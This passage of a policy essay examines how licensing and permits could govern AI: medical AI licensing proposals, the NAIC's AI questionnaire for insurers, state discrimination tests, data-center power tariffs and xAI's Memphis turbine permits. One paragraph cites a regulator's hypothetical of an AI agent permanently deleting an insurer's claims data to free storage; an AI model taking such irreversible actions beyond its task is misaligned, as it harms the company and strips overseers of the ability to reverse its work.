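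Some researchers want to license the AI itself. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) point out that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Language models can do a much wider range of work, which is hard to assess under a system designed for single-purpose devices. According to CHLPI, a health law center at Harvard, the researchers propose that a developer get a license for its base model and that the licensing authority decide which medical tasks the model may perform.

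The table compares a doctor's career with this proposal, as summarized by the health policy institute Penn LDI, and with a similar idea that Utah has put to its medical licensing board.

| For a doctor | For an AI system |
|---|---|
| Licensing exams | Minimum performance on each permitted task |
| Supervised residency | A "digital residency" that the state monitors |
| Complaints to a medical board | Complaints to a "digital board" |
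| Probation or retraining | Probation, a required patch or extra safeguards |
| Suspension or loss of the license | Suspension or loss of the license |
| A record in a national data bank | A public database of disciplined models |

The supervising clinician and institution would be liable while the AI had a restricted license or did riskier work. Liability would shift to the developer as the AI did lower-risk work more independently, so whoever was best placed to prevent mistakes would pay for them.

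Bressman is still cautious about autonomous AI. The 2025 proposal says that independent practice "may still be a stretch", and Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach to Doctronic a flawed playbook. Bressman's proposed license would require evidence of a model's competence before it could practice independently.

Exams are a weak test for AI. Language models already pass medical licensing exams, but *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) argues that correct answers do not show clinical judgment, and that a model cannot be held accountable for its decisions. A human candidate has also spent years treating patients under supervision, so the exam is only part of the evidence. For an AI, most of the evidence would have to come from the digital residency.

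It is also unclear what a license for a model would cover. Unlike a doctor, a model can run as thousands of copies, and other companies can build it into products with different instructions and tools. A license for the base model would therefore be weak evidence of how each product behaves. Updates can also change a model's behavior in ways its developer did not expect, while a doctor who takes a course is still the same doctor. The authority would have to decide which updates required a new residency.

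Sanctions would also work differently, because a model has no livelihood to lose as a doctor does, so the threat has to deter its developer. Suspending a popular model could interrupt care for many more patients than suspending one doctor, and a board might hesitate to do it. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 editorial by Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, raises related doubts and names defining the responsible parties and finding regulators with enough expertise as the main difficulties.

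Copying also has an advantage, because a developer can correct every copy of a model at once, while other doctors may go on making a mistake after a board disciplines one of them for it. A board can use this advantage only if the developer holds the license, reports errors from every product that uses the model and needs approval for major changes. Such a license would resemble California's permits for driverless cars more than a doctor's license. It would also need new legislation wherever the law lets only people practice medicine.

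### Do boards protect patients or doctors?

Most members of medical boards are doctors, who could lose work to AI. Critics can reasonably suspect that a board will demand more evidence from an AI than from a new doctor, and the profession's politics lends some support to that suspicion. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports that the AMA's delegates voted in June 2026 to seek laws under which AI would work at the treating doctor's direction. A resolution proposed to the AMA's private practice section would go further and have the association draft a model law to stop the Federation from enabling independent licenses for AI. The resolution makes no exception for a system that proves safer than doctors.

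But the AMA represents doctors, while medical boards are state agencies whose job is to protect patients. California's board stayed neutral on AB 1979, although a nurses' union sponsored the bill. The Federation has warned boards against overregulation and says in its guidance that doctors who underrate AI may miss tools that would help their patients. The opponents of AB 1979 include hospitals and the medical software company Epic, which stand to gain if AI can do more clinical work.

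Boards also need doctors' knowledge, because judging whether a blood thinner was safe for someone with failing kidneys takes medical training. A board without doctors would have to hire them as advisers. A better safeguard than excluding doctors is to make boards publish, before they see a particular product, what evidence they would accept, and to include patients and software experts in the decision. Antitrust law also limits what boards controlled by practitioners can do to keep out competitors.

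Patients who can't easily see a doctor have the most to lose if boards are too strict. Mello, the Stanford scholar who questioned parts of Utah's agreement, also wrote in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the problems behind it were real. Many patients face physical or financial barriers to seeing a doctor for a renewal, and doctors often aren't paid for handling renewal requests by email. A board evaluating an AI system should compare it with the care these patients actually get, as Utah's office did.

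## How do insurance regulators examine the AI that insurers use?

State insurance commissioners can ask how an insurer's AI works for as long as the insurer sells policies in the state. An insurer's license comes with regular inspections, so commissioners don't have to wait until something goes wrong, as medical boards usually do before looking at a doctor's use of AI. Insurers generally don't need separate permission to start using AI, whereas a robotaxi company needs a permit before its cars drive.

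### What the license lets a commissioner check

An insurer needs a license in each state where it does business. In most states it must also file its prices for car and home insurance, and in some, such as California, it can't charge them until the commissioner approves them. If the insurer used a model to help set the prices, the state's actuaries can ask what data went into it and reject a filing that the insurer can't justify. Commissioners also review the wording of many policies, including their exclusions. But these filings reveal little about the software that handles claims, and life insurers generally don't need approval for their prices.

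A commissioner can investigate claims software through a market conduct exam, a review of how an insurer treats its customers. If a home insurer used software to estimate roof damage from photographs, for example, examiners could compare the estimates in a sample of claims with repair bills. If the software regularly led the insurer to underpay, the commissioner could fine the insurer, order it to pay what it owed or, in a serious case, suspend its license.

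Financial exams check whether an insurer can pay future claims. Each state usually examines the insurers based there at least once every five years. AI is relevant to these exams because an insurer whose model sets prices too low can lose money on thousands of policies before anyone notices. California has finalized a rule that requires insurers to assess how AI, among other risks, could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

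### The 2023 bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the states and territories, drafts model laws and bulletins that each state can adopt or change, but it can't make law itself. Its members unanimously adopted a model bulletin on AI on December 4, 2023, according to slides from WLF (2024), a legal policy group.

Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written program for managing any AI that makes or supports decisions about consumers. Senior managers should answer to the board for the program, which covers how the company chooses, tests and monitors its AI systems, including those it buys. Insurers should put more effort into managing systems that could do more harm, so a tool that recommends denying claims needs more attention than one that sorts incoming mail.

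The bulletin is based on laws that most states already had, such as those against unfair trade practices and unfair handling of claims. It adds guidance on how to comply with them, so a commissioner might struggle to punish an insurer just for lacking a written program. But if the insurer's software broke the law, the lack of a program would suggest that the insurer had been careless. The bulletin also reminds insurers not to discriminate unfairly but, as WLF pointed out, doesn't define unfair discrimination.

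By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Some of the other states, including Colorado and New York, have their own rules.

### Four exhibits for examiners

The bulletin set out what insurers should prepare, but examiners still needed a standard way to check it. An NAIC working group wrote a questionnaire called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and by August 2026 had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The questionnaire supplements the handbooks that examiners already use. Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) released on August 31, has four parts, and regulators can use as many as they need.

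In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in 12 named parts of its business, from marketing to reinsurance, and how many it added recently. It also reports how many models directly affect consumers and how many could materially affect its finances. A system can contain several models, so a claims system that used one model to read photographs of a damaged car and another to estimate the repair cost would count as one system and two models.

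A model can have a direct effect on consumers even if it only advises an employee, so an insurer can't leave it out of its counts just because a person makes the final decision. But the counts don't show how many people each model affects, so a model that screens a million claims counts the same as one that screens a hundred. Regulators can learn more from the model inventory, which they can request with Exhibit A. It lists each model's purpose, its effects and the insurer's own rating of its risk.

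Exhibit B covers governance and has two versions, and the answers are not scored. In the narrative version, the insurer explains who runs its AI program, how it tests models, whether the testers are independent of the developers, and whether the company cut staff when it introduced a system that affects consumers. In the checklist version, the insurer lists the document and page number that cover each of 16 subjects, such as data privacy and consumer complaints. According to the instructions, the questions create no new requirements for an insurer's program.

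Like California's undefined standard of "unreasonable risk" for driverless cars, the lack of a score gives companies no number to aim for, but it also lets two examiners reach different conclusions about the same answers. A page number shows only that a policy exists. A company could require adjusters to check the software's estimates but give them so many claims that they approve each one in seconds.

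In Exhibit C, the insurer answers 15 questions about each high-risk model, including what it does, who built it, what its known limitations are, and how the insurer tested it before use and monitors it now. The insurer must also disclose any action regulators have taken concerning the model, to the extent the law permits.

The insurer decides which models are high-risk. To make this harder to abuse, regulators want to see inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, so having an employee review a model's output shouldn't lower its rating. But version 5.0 defines inherent risk as the risk of "economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting", a definition that comes from financial exams. Software that wrongly denied many small claims might cost the insurer little and still do great harm to its customers. Exhibit C separately covers models that could harm consumers illegally, but the risk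 ratings in the inventory would be more useful if the definition also included that harm.

In Exhibit D, the insurer explains how its models use each of 24 types of data, including criminal convictions, social media, facial analysis and aerial images, and where each came from. The answers can reveal a source that the law forbids or customers would not expect, but not whether a permitted source is acting as a proxy for a forbidden one. For example, a model that isn't given an applicant's race might still treat people differently by race because it uses their ZIP codes. Detecting this requires testing the model's results.

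### What 12 states learned

The NAIC tried out the questionnaire before asking its members to adopt it. The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) named ten participating states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. The pilot ran from March through September 2026, and regulators from the 12 states met almost every week to share their observations.

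The states mostly approached insurers based within their borders. Some added the questionnaire to an exam they had already planned, while others sent it out on its own, and each state could change the questions. This flexibility let states try different approaches, but it makes their results hard to compare.

The lessons the NAIC published in August are about the form itself. Companies had trouble telling whether a question was about an AI system or a model, and they disagreed about what counted as a material financial effect. Version 5.0 defines these terms more carefully. It also makes explicit several requests that earlier versions only implied, especially the one for a model inventory. The August summary gives no totals for the AI systems that insurers reported and doesn't assess whether their controls work.

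The working group also heard evidence about the controls from outside the pilot. On August 13, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the group that when he asks insurers how they govern AI, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He said most of what he hears comes from conversations, and he has not seen much documentation. He also said that most AI agents at insurers, which can take a series of actions on their own, are still in early pilots.

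Imsirovic suggested that an insurer should be able to give an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. The current exhibits don't include a request for one, but it would be simple to add. A company whose reviewers had never overruled the software in a year would need to explain why, since the software might be excellent or the reviewers might be approving whatever it recommended.

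Regulators at the meeting also considered irreversible errors. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance division contrasted a chatbot that gives a customer false information, which an employee can correct, with an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims data to free up storage. The narrative version of Exhibit B addresses this by requiring the insurer to explain how it assesses the autonomy of its AI systems and whether it can reverse their actions.

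The working group planned to revise the questionnaire twice more and consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in November 2026. State regulators can choose whether to use the exhibits, regardless of that vote. According to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), the supplement is not a product certification, a rating system or a new insurance law.

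### What insurers objected to

*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton) reports that trade groups criticized the project heavily before the pilot began. In December 2025, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93 percent of the life insurance industry's assets, asked for a "targeted, streamlined" tool that protected confidentiality (ACLI, 2025). It sent more detailed comments in July 2026, after its members had some experience with the pilot. The NAIC accepted some of the ACLI's requests in version 5.0 and turned down others.

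| What the life insurers wanted in July | What version 5.0 does |
|---|---|
| Leave legal and compliance tools, and services for insurance agents, out of the count | Removes both categories |
| Leave out simple, transparent statistical models | Includes them and counts them separately |
| Drop Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | Keeps it for models of any risk level, with one column fewer |
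| Let a company send the same answers to several states | Lets regulators accept earlier answers that are still current |
| Spell out how states will protect confidential answers | Relies on each state's own confidentiality law |

The argument about simple models mainly concerned generalized linear models, which insurers have used for decades. These models predict the cost of claims by weighting and combining factors such as a driver's age or annual mileage. The ACLI argued that regulators already understand these models and that including them would add a great deal of reporting for little benefit. It cited the European Union's insurance authority, which had found that the risks come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from the models' structure.

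That finding also supports the regulators, because the supplement is largely a set of questions about governance. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) quotes the NAIC's view that these models are "not without risk of causing unfair discrimination". A simple formula can overcharge people as easily as a complex one if the insurer gives it bad data. But the ACLI's objection about the workload is reasonable, and the NAIC partly accepted it. Regulators can now read the counts in Exhibit A and decide not to examine the simple models further.

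The NAIC tells regulators that whenever they request information from an insurer, they should cite the laws that keep its answers confidential. Those protections vary by state, so an insurer that describes its fraud detection model to 12 states relies on 12 different laws to keep the details from competitors and fraudsters.

Insurers also wanted to know whether they had to take part. The exhibits are optional for regulators, but that doesn't make them optional for insurers. The NAIC tells regulators to cite their examination authority or another power when they ask for information, and an insurer under examination generally has to open its records. An insurer that receives the questionnaire outside an exam may have more room to refuse, depending on the power the state cites. The pilot gave participants no immunity, and its terms expressly allowed states to take other regulatory action over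 AI while it was running.

### Where states require tests

A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, lets the state's insurance commissioner demand more than answers to a questionnaire. It forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or certain other traits. Outside data could include credit records, shopping habits or social media. The commissioner writes the detailed rules for each type of insurance. Life insurers have had to follow governance rules since November 2023, and Colorado extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. These insurers must document how they test for unfair discrimination and what they do about the results.

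Colorado proposed a more exact requirement in its September 2023 draft rule on testing by life insurers. Life insurers often don't know an applicant's race, so they would estimate it from names and addresses, a method that is unreliable for individuals but more useful for large groups. They would then compare approval rates between racial groups. If an insurer approved 90 percent of white applicants and 83 percent of Black applicants, the difference would exceed the draft's limit of five percentage points. If it was also statistically significant, the insurer would have to investigate which data had caused it.

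A gap like this doesn't prove that the insurer did anything wrong. Insurers are allowed to charge more for higher risks, and one group of applicants may on average have more health problems than another. Under Colorado's law, the discrimination is unfair when a group's results are worse than the data's reasonable connection to losses and costs can explain. The test measures the gap, but insurers and regulators can still disagree about how close that connection must be.

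New York pursued a similar aim without a new law. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services sent insurers Circular Letter No. 7, which explains how existing law applies to AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. Under the letter, an insurer should check whether its system has a disproportionately bad effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should identify a legitimate reason for the practice and look for a less discriminatory way to achieve the same purpose.

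Colorado's commissioner has a stronger legal position than New York's department, because an insurer that fails to test in Colorado has broken a binding rule. An insurer in New York could argue that the letter only interprets the law and that the department must prove the insurer broke the law itself. But New York could address every type of insurance in one document, while Colorado has had to write rules for one type after another.

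The questionnaire is less demanding than either. An insurer has to describe its tests for unfair discrimination, but the NAIC doesn't specify which test to run or how large a gap is acceptable. Some states may soon ask for more. Connecticut, which took part in the pilot, has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would require insurers to have a way to stop unauthorized actions by AI (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). California's insurance department is asking insurers how they use AI and plans a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

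In September 2026, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress introduced the Doctors Not AI Act, which would set a stricter rule for coverage denials. Health insurers could use AI to help process claims, but only a licensed professional could deny coverage as medically unnecessary. Faegre Drinker reports that the professional would have to review the patient's circumstances independently.

### Models from companies without a license

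Insurers buy many of their models from other companies. Like many other permits, an insurance license binds only the deployer, in this case the insurer. Many states also license the advisory organizations that supply insurers with shared loss statistics, but a typical software vendor needs no permission from an insurance commissioner.

Regulators hold insurers responsible for the AI they buy from vendors. Under the bulletin, insurers should investigate their vendors and, where they can, negotiate contracts that let them audit the vendors and require the vendors to cooperate with regulators. Insurers report in Exhibit C who built each high-risk model and whether they can modify it themselves. If an insurer can't explain how a vendor's model makes decisions, the commissioner can tell the insurer to stop using it.

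This works best for large insurers, which can threaten to take their business elsewhere. A small insurer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Imsirovic told the working group that rights to test a model and to be told about important updates can be much harder to obtain than other safeguards. Without those rights, a vendor could change how a model behaves while the insurer kept relying on tests of the old version.

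Regulators who examine insurers one at a time can also miss a problem that several insurers share. Suppose ten home insurers use the same model to estimate roof damage, and it often misclassifies hail damage as ordinary wear. Each insurer would see only its own disputed claims. A commissioner who found the fault in one exam could make that insurer stop using the model, but would then have to find out which other insurers had bought it. The vendors' names in Exhibits C and D would help if regulators compared the answers across companies.

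Another NAIC working group, on third-party data and models, has been developing a framework under which vendors would register with regulators. The NAIC drew on this framework when it defined "third party" in version 5.0. A commissioner could use the registry to find out which companies supply models to insurers and whom to contact when a model fails. If registration also required vendors to share test results and report major updates, regulators could examine a widely used model once, and each insurer would only have to show how it used the model.

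A commissioner would probably need a new statute to make vendors register, but might be able to put the duty on insurers instead, by allowing them to use models only from registered vendors. Some vendors might then decide that the insurance market wasn't worth the trouble of registering. That is a particular risk with companies that sell general-purpose language models, because insurance may be a small part of their business. Exempting these companies would keep their models available to insurers, but the registry would leave out some of the most widely used AI in the industry.

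## What can utility commissions and local permit offices demand of AI data centers?

Large AI models run in data centers, which need land and a lot of electricity. State utility commissions approve the terms on which utilities supply that electricity. Local governments decide where a data center can go, and some also issue air permits for its generators. These bodies can make a data center's owner pay for new power lines, limit noise or install pollution controls. Unlike insurance commissioners, they have not used their powers to ask how the AI works.

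### How a large-load tariff works

A tariff is a legally binding rulebook that a utility files and its state commission approves, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Very large electric customers and the PUC process*. A large-load tariff resembles a general permit because its terms are public and apply to any electricity customer above a certain size. Minnesota's commission also reviews each customer's contract and can approve it, reject it or add conditions, as an agency can with a specific permit.

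These tariffs mainly protect a utility's other customers. A utility may have to build lines, substations and power plants before a data center opens. If the data center closes early or never opens, households and small businesses can end up paying for equipment nobody needs. This happened from the 1970s to the 1990s, when paper mills, car plants and textile factories shut down, according to CoBank's *The state of large load rate design*. Jaffe (2025), in *Utilities adopt large load tariffs to cope with the costs*, reports that subsidiaries of American Electric Power (AEP), a large utility company, acquired 750 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity for data centers that never materialized.

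The main protection is the minimum bill. Large customers pay for the energy they use, plus a demand charge that is based on their highest demand during the month and helps pay for the equipment needed to meet it. Suppose a data center contracts for 100 MW, about the average use of 80,000 American homes, under a tariff with an 80 percent minimum. If its demand peaks at 50 MW one month, it still pays the demand charge for 80 MW. At an illustrative $10 per kilowatt, that is $800,000 instead of $500,000. If its demand peaked at 95 MW, it would pay for 95 MW, so the minimum costs nothing extra for a company that forecasts its needs accurately.

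The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026) includes a model tariff that combines this minimum with other common conditions.

| Condition | What it would mean for a 100 MW data center in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|
| Minimum bill | It pays the demand charge for at least 80 MW every month once it reaches full size. |
| Contract length | It can take three to five years to build up to 100 MW, then commits to at least five more. |
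| Collateral | It guarantees the cost of its connection and grid upgrades. The guarantee shrinks as it meets milestones. |
| Exit fee | After its initial term, it can drop to 80 MW for free with four years' notice. For a larger cut, it owes up to five years of minimum payments, or the utility's unrecovered costs if those are higher. |
| Grid upgrades | It pays for upgrades that the utility would not have needed without it. |
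| Interruption | It can choose a cheaper service and agree to cut its use in a grid emergency. |

The model tariff's terms on grid upgrades conflict. One clause charges a data center the whole cost of an upgrade it made necessary, even if other customers benefit, but the tariff's definitions charge it only in proportion to its own benefit. If a data center made a $100 million line necessary and received 70 percent of the benefit, it would owe $100 million under the clause and $70 million under the definitions. The commissioners probably intended to charge the whole cost, because they strengthened the guidance on these costs at the meeting where they voted, according to the commission's summary, *PUC Releases Final Order Establishing First-of-Its-Kind Large Load Model Tariff Framework* (2026). But each utility will have to decide which rule to use in its own tariff.

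The interruption clause can increase local air pollution. A company that agrees to cut its use and then refuses must pay back its discount for the entire contract, but running its computers on its own generators counts as cutting its use. This relieves the grid but exposes neighbors to the exhaust. Participants at a January 2026 roundtable of state regulators described cloud and AI data centers as essentially unwilling to accept interruptions, according to NARUC (2026), the national association of utility commissions. Those that do accept are therefore likely to have generators.

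### How common the tariffs are

The Smart Electric Power Alliance and the North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center keep a national database of these tariffs. As of March 31, 2026, it listed 77 tariffs and service rules at 60 utilities in 36 states, according to *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026). Regulators had approved 51 of them, and the other 26 were awaiting a decision.

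Published figures on the growth of these tariffs disagree. Lindemann and Haynes count 14 approvals from 2018 through 2024 and 29 in 2025; the remaining eight presumably date from early 2026. CoBank used the same database and repeats the figure of 14, but it also reports 20 approvals in 2024 alone, and both figures can't be right. Lindemann and Haynes's figures are safer because they maintain the database. By their count, regulators approved about twice as many tariffs in 2025 as in the previous seven years combined.

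The terms vary widely. By CoBank's count, only 33 of the 77 specify a numerical minimum bill, which averages about 80 percent of contracted demand, and 44 require extra collateral. In Virginia, Dominion Energy requires $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or $150 million for a 100 MW data center, though a company with good credit can avoid up to 70 percent of that. Dominion's customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, but only 60 percent of the generation. The difference makes sense because a utility can sell spare electricity more easily than it can reuse a line built for one customer.

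Some evidence suggests that the tariffs discourage speculation. Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project and build wherever they can get power first. AEP's Ohio subsidiary adopted a tariff with an eight-year minimum contract, which can add nearly $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100 MW data center. Jaffe reports that connection requests fell by half. Many of the missing requests were probably speculative, though the cost may also have driven away small companies with serious plans. As one participant pointed out at NARUC's roundtable, nobody yet knows whether the tariffs will protect other customers over 10 or 15 years.

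### Pennsylvania's thresholds and Wisconsin's rewrite

Pennsylvania's model tariff applies to a customer that needs at least 50 MW, or to a group of customers close to each other that together need 100 MW. The utilities PPL and FirstEnergy wanted a threshold of 200 MW, partly to spare ordinary factories. The state's consumer advocate wanted 25 MW and warned that a company could split a large data center into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. The commission kept its original thresholds but let utilities apply the tariff to smaller customers case by case. A data center can't avoid the threshold by generating some of its own power.

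The commission adopted the model tariff on April 30, 2026, and issued the order on May 12. The model is guidance for the tariffs that utilities will file later, so it doesn't bind a data center until its utility adopts similar terms. In return, the order calls for utilities to finish studying a data center's connection request within six months and to refund half the study fee for each further 90 days they take.

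The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin went further and rewrote one utility's proposal. We Energies had applied in March 2025 for a tariff covering only customers of 500 MW or more. The commission announced on April 24 in *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026) that it had lowered the threshold to 100 MW, lengthened the minimum contract to 15 years, and removed an option that would have let data centers pay only 75 percent of the cost of generating facilities. On a $1 billion power plant, that option would have left $250 million for others to pay.

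Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their territory, so the Wisconsin commission could not simply have turned the data centers away. It explained that without a new tariff, they would still have received electricity, but without terms designed to protect other customers. A commission can make a connection expensive, but it has much less power to refuse one than California's DMV has to refuse a driverless car permit. The Wisconsin commission also stated that it doesn't regulate the permitting, construction or operation of data centers.

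### Zoning and moratoria

Local governments can reject data centers more easily. Under zoning law, a city or county may allow them "by right" in certain areas, so that anyone who meets the published standards can build. It may instead require a special permit for each one, which lets officials negotiate. Loudoun County, Virginia, home to one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, switched to case-by-case approval in March 2025.

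Typical permit conditions limit noise at the property line, restrict the hours for testing backup generators, or require the owner to cool its computers with recycled water. A town can check most of them with a sound meter or a water bill. But it needs to set them before construction, when the owner can still move the fans or choose another cooling system. Neighbors who discover the noise later may have to sue. Residents near xAI's power plant in Mississippi have brought a proposed class action over the noise, and the company has asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

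A moratorium stops new applications for a fixed time so that officials can write rules. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project near the city's drinking water wells. A pause is useful to a town that has never dealt with a data center, but it does little for the country as a whole because a developer can apply in the next county.

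Water and air permits often come from other agencies. For example, the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation handles the permit for a wastewater recycling plant linked to xAI's first Memphis data center (*Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025*, 2025). Air permits have caused the most conflict for xAI.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, opened its Colossus data center in South Memphis in June 2024 and used gas turbines to help power it. The company had installed 35 turbines without any permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The center represents groups that oppose the turbines. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the position that temporary turbines didn't need one if they stayed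 for less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected that the department was relying on an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that usually covers things like construction equipment.

On July 2, 2025, the department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines that could generate up to 247 MW. The permit set several detailed conditions:

- The turbines may emit no more than 87 tons of smog-forming pollution in any 12 months, according to the news report *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*.
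- They must have equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, reported.
- The company must report twice a year, keep monitoring records for five years and limit how often it starts and stops the turbines, according to Particle.news' *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site*.
- The permit expires on January 2, 2027, as Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, reported.

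xAI told WREG, a local television station, that its controls would make the plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". But a satellite image from the day before the permit showed at least 24 turbines on the site, nine more than the permit covered. The head of the health department, Michelle Taylor, had been frank about what an air permit means. She said that it shows only that an application meets the legal requirements, and "does not mean a project is healthy", according to Dries, in *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*.

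The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed, arguing that xAI had run the temporary turbines illegally and that the department should have delayed the permit for the permanent ones. The county's air pollution board voted six to one on December 15, 2025, to end the appeal, the Tri-State Defender reported. xAI had removed the temporary turbines by then, which helped its case. Its lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud", and the department's lawyer said the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised that the temporary turbines needed no permit.

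The EPA has since ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP in a related case. The Memphis permit survived, but neighbors of the site filed a federal class action in September 2026, Akers reports in *Nashville attorney among representation in lawsuit involving Memphis xAI data center*.

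The permit's conditions are as precise as any that California sets for driverless cars, but they took effect late. Such conditions apply only once an agency requires the permit that contains them. The department had decided that the first turbines didn't need a permit, so xAI ran Colossus for about a year before any of the conditions applied.

### The power plant across the state line

xAI's next data center, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but the company put the turbines that power it just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that they would need no permit, because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026. By then the plant had at least 27 turbines, which could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP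 lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. In July a Reuters analysis counted 59 turbines without permits, as reported in Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026).

On October 30, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the case proceed. The judge accepted that the state had told xAI its view, but held that the court did not have to follow that view. The ruling does not change the Memphis permit, but it rejects an argument much like the one the health department used there.

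Mississippi's regulator has kept siding with the company. In August 2026 it signed an agreed order with xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Southern Environmental Law Center called the order "a stark reversal" of the company's promise to run the turbines for one year, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* (2026). In November the regulator heard two days of testimony against the company's permits for a permanent plant in Southaven and upheld them, according to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*.

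The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. But the data center cost $20 billion, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026), and a company racing its rivals might decide that a fine costs less than a year's delay. The NAACP has also asked for an order to stop the turbines, which would be harder to ignore, though the company's reliance on the state's advice may count in its favor when the judge decides.

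### Should power depend on what the models do?

Control over electricity gives an agency unusual leverage, because chips are useless without power and a company can't move a data center as quickly as it can release a new version of a model. But the conditions in these tariffs and permits concern cost, reliability, noise, water and pollution, not how the computing is used. A data center training a model that could break into banks would owe the same minimum bill as one storing photographs, if both had the same demand.

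Utility law encourages tariffs that treat all industries alike. CoBank found that most approved tariffs do this, partly to avoid undue discrimination between customers. Several regulators at NARUC's roundtable also thought it better to define large customers by how they use electricity than by what business they are in.

No commission or council appears to have made a utility connection or a building permit depend on the safety of an AI model. The closest proposals would give commissions more say over where data centers go. In Minnesota, a coalition that includes at least one major data center company wants the utility commission to take charge of siting and also rule on water use and air emissions, apparently to get around local opposition. In Virginia, opponents of data centers have sought a similar power for their commission as a way to limit construction. Both commissions objected that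 the work would be costly and outside their expertise. As of January 2026, no state commission had such a role.

The federal government did cite the use of a model in the Southaven case, but as a reason to leave the power plant alone. When the Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit in June 2026, the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security. It revealed that the military had used Grok, xAI's model, to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*. On October 19, the court refused to end the case. If officials can cite a model's importance to defend its power supply, it is fair to ask whether the model's dangers should also be considered in decisions about that supply.

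The argument for going further is that few other agencies have leverage over the companies that train the most capable models. A developer in a hurry to connect a 500 MW data center might well agree to outside safety tests, or to report serious incidents, in exchange for a place in the queue. Commissions already ask for more than the cost of wires. Pennsylvania's model tariff, for example, has large customers pay up to $1 million a year into programs that help poor households with their bills.

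Even so, the objections to safety conditions are stronger. A commission's staff can forecast electricity demand but have no way to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The utility's customer may be a landlord, or a cloud company that rents computers to hundreds of others without knowing what they run. Cutting off its power would shut down a hospital's records system along with the dangerous model, and the model's developer could probably rent computers in another state. Data center developers in Oregon are already shifting toward utilities with more flexible queues, and xAI's turbines show that a company can supply much of its own power. A safety condition would also have to meet the legal requirement that permit conditions relate to the permit's purpose.

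Commissions could make better use of their position by sharing information. Pennsylvania's model tariff calls for utilities to publish a list of connection requests by size and zip code, without the customers' names. A commission could confidentially give those names to whichever state or federal agency is responsible for AI. Electricity use gives only a rough idea of how much computing a company does, and can't show whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. But an agency with the right expertise could use this information to decide which data centers to ask about, and large new ones would appear on the list years before they opened.

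## Can a permitting agency tell whether an AI system meets its conditions?

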